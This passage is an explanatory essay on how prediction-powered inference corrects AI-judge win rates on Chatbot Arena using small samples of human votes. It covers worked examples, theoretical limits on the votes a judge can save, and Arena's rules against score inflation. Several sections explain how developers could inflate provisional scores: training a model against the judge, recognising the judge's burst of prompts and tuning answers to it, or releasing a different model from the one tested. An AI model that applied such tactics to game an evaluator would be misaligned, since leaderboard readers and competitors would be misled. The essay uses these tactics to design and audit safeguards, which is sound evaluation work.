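An operator can combine many judge verdicts with a few human votes through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the votes to measure the judge's error. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to model evaluation. The paper is separate from Arena's product and more than two years older, although Angelopoulos also co-wrote the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena.

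In its simplest form, the estimator is

corrected win rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the judge gives a new model a win rate of 58% on 10,000 battles. People vote on another 400 battles, drawn at random from the same source, and give the model 52%. On those 400 battles the judge gives it 57%, so the judge's score is 5 percentage points too high. The corrected win rate is 58 + (52 − 57), or 53%. If the opponents all have the same rating, the model's lead over them falls from 56 rating points to 21.

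The same sum can be written as 52 + (58 − 57). The estimate then starts from the votes, and the judge's scores serve only to estimate how the 400 battles differ from the 10,000. A judge that overrates the model equally on both samples doesn't change the result. Suppose the developer has trained against the judge, which now gives the model 70% on the large sample and 69% on the small one, while people still give it 52%. The corrected rate is 52 + (70 − 69), which is still 53%, and the operator doesn't need to know whether or how the developer inflated the score.

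The simple version can waste votes if the judge is mediocre. If the judge agrees with people in 75% of the 400 battles, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.54 percentage points, while the 400 votes alone would give 2.50. Boyeau and colleagues therefore multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible:

corrected win rate = 52% + λ × (58% − 57%)

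The best λ is about 0.48, which gives a rate of 52.5% and a standard error of 2.18 points. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the votes, λ is zero and the estimate remains 52%. To correct a whole leaderboard, the researchers apply the same idea to the Bradley–Terry fit. They add the judge's verdicts on the large sample and subtract its verdicts on the battles that people also decided, both weighted by λ.

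They tested the method on 16,000 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 models, pretending that only a few of the votes were available. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the available votes were worth 20–25% more than they would have been alone. Across all the judges tested, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction that needs only a small set of human labels. In its tests on Chatbot Arena data, judges' raw verdicts sometimes distorted the order of the models, and the correction brought the order closer to the voters'.

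The correction depends on the human sample being random. If the 400 votes come from enthusiasts who visit on launch day, the corrected rate describes what enthusiasts like. Boyeau and colleagues provide a reweighted version for samples that differ in known ways, but it can't correct for differences the operator hasn't noticed.

A developer could also undermine the correction by answering the two samples differently. The judge's 10,000 prompts might arrive within an hour, while voters' prompts arrive over days. If the developer recognises the burst and tunes its answers to the judge, the judge might report 70% on the large sample but still 57% on the small one. The simple estimate would then be 52 + (70 − 57), or 65%, so 13 of the 18 percentage points of inflation would remain. The operator can prevent this by mixing the two streams of prompts, and can detect it by comparing the judge's scores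 on the two samples, because random samples of these sizes should rarely differ by more than about 5 points.

Arena's published description of AutoEval mentions no correction of this kind. The fit includes human votes, but only on the other models, so they can't show how the reward model errs in scoring the new model.

Arena would also need a version that allows for uneven pairing, since some models meet more often than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides one that gives more weight to votes on pairs the site rarely shows. In large samples, it is at least as precise as using the votes alone. The paper also proves that if the judge is imperfect, the operator has to keep randomly choosing some of the pairs that people vote on, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

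### How many votes a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method of this kind can make the votes worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's votes on single battles. The judge can account for only a share ρ² of the variation in votes, and people have to supply the rest. The table applies the formula to 400 votes on an evenly matched model, ignoring ties and assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

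| Judge agrees with voters | Correlation ρ | 400 votes are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 417 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 533 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 784 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,111 |

Training a model against the judge tends to move it up this table, because a judge that favours nearly everything the model writes can no longer predict which battles the model will lose. If the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the corrected score stays unbiased, but using the judge saves hardly any votes.

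The paper's best-known result is that if the judge agrees with people no more often than the new model succeeds at its task, no such method can make the votes worth more than twice as many votes used alone. This limit holds even when agreement is high. For example, if a model wins 90% of its battles, a judge that always declares it the winner agrees with voters 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which battles make up the other 10%.

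That condition often fails on an arena, where a good new model may win 55% of its battles while the judge agrees with voters in 75%. The general ceiling still applies, and according to the table, a judge would need about 85% agreement to double the value of the votes. The eight judges that Kargi and Salinas tested agreed with voters in 72–78% of the battles where both picked a winner, which corresponds to multiplying the value of the votes by 1.2 to 1.4. When Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, this factor stayed below two for all six models. Dorner and colleagues allow for larger savings when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator, and Arena's reward model fits that description well. Nobody outside Arena can calculate what it would save, because its accuracy on single battles isn't available to them.

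Reducing the standard error to 5 rating points takes about 4,800 votes without a judge and 3,600 with one that agrees with voters 75% of the time. No operator can collect that many within an hour of release. With 400 votes, even the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 15 points, slightly more than the 13-point error assumed above for an ordinary provisional score. An early correction therefore adds a little noise to the scores of honestly trained models, but it protects against the few scores that are badly inflated.

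### Adjusting a score before anyone has voted

In the first hour, the operator has only the judge's record on older models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use that record to remove errors the judge has made before. For each judge they fit

judge's log-odds = c × (difference in human strength) + bias

The log-odds are the logarithm of expected wins divided by expected losses. The constant c measures how strongly the judge reacts to a difference that people would notice, and the bias depends on features such as length and formatting. Suppose a judge's log-odds for a new model against an established one are 0.60, which would be a lead of 104 points without correction. If c is 1.25 and the new model's longer answers account for 0.10 of the log-odds, the difference in strength is (0.60 − 0.10)/1.25 = 0.40,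 or 69 points.

On Chatbot Arena data, this method had the lowest rating error of those the researchers compared. It assumes that the judge treats new and old models alike once the measured features are accounted for. If a developer exploits a weakness in the judge that nobody measured, that assumption fails and the adjusted score stays inflated. More judge verdicts also can't determine the scale, because they would look the same if every human strength were twice as large and c half as large. Only human votes can distinguish the two cases.

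### What Arena's rules prevent

Arena wrote its current rules for scores based on votes. It lists a public model once the model's rating has settled, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. After the Llama 4 episode, Arena promised in a statement quoted by Willison to update its policies to prevent the same confusion from happening again. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm that the tested and released models are identical and publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score.

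The rules also changed during 2026. In April, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A developer could have used the prompt to ask for longer or friendlier answers. The October text omits this permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

| Route to a higher score | Arena's rule | What remains possible |
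|---|---|---|
| Releasing a different model from the one tested | Written confirmation, and removal if they differ | A difference that Arena doesn't detect |
| Stopping a test that is going badly | Not allowed for public models | Withdrawing an unreleased model |
| Testing many versions | "Preliminary" label on votes from before the release | Keeping the number of versions private |
| Withdrawing the model soon after the score | Access for at least 30 days | Withdrawing it later |
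| Training against the judge | None published | All of it |

The rule on identical models prevents a repeat of the Llama 4 case if Arena can detect a difference between the tested and released versions. Arena doesn't describe how it checks. An operator could send the same prompts to both versions and test whether people, or the judge, can tell the answers apart. But a developer who tunes a model to the reward model and then releases exactly that model complies with every rule in the table. The policy doesn't mention AutoEval, so it is unclear whether 1,000 votes are enough to replace an AutoEval score.

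### Whether to publish before the votes arrive

Early publication saves more time for some models than for others. According to Arena's changelog, Claude Fable 5 joined the code, text, document and vision leaderboards on 10 June 2026, the day after its launch and seven weeks before AutoEval existed. Muse Spark 1.1 joined the text and code leaderboards on 10 July but didn't join the vision leaderboard until 27 July. A judge could have supplied a vision score 17 days earlier. Early publication is probably most useful for models that nobody tested before release and for leaderboards that few people visit.

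Rare subjects are a better reason to use a provisional score than speed is, because votes on them may stay scarce for months. Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 and found that the top model's true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 29th. A judge can decide thousands of extra mathematics battles without asking visitors for more votes, and the operator pays only to generate and score the answers. But the shortage of votes also makes the judge's errors in that subject harder to find, so these scores need the widest intervals. To collect more votes, the operator could direct more of the visitors who ask mathematical questions to battles with the new model.

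However, a provisional score gets its attention on launch day, before votes correct it. An inflated score usually does little harm to someone choosing a model. If the score was 18 points too high and they passed over a model that is really 18 points better, people would prefer the better model's answers in about 53 of 100 battles. Competitors can lose much more. On Arena's October leaderboard, an extra 18 points would have moved the tenth-place model to second.

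Even after votes lower the score, the developer may also keep the customers and press coverage it gained that week, so the votes can correct the score without removing the reward for inflating it. We can only guess how large that reward is, because there appears to be no public data on how many readers of a launch-day score ever see the later one.

Early publication seems justified if the operator shows a range instead of a rank, starts collecting random votes at release, and keeps both the provisional score and the vote-based score public. It is much harder to justify if developers can query the judge as often as they like, because the launch-day score then rewards whoever tuned most to the judge. An operator could reduce that reward by printing, next to each new provisional score, the average gap between the developer's past provisional scores and the vote-based scores that followed. Readers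 would then discount the scores of companies whose models usually fall once people vote. With only one or two past models, though, the average would mostly reflect chance.
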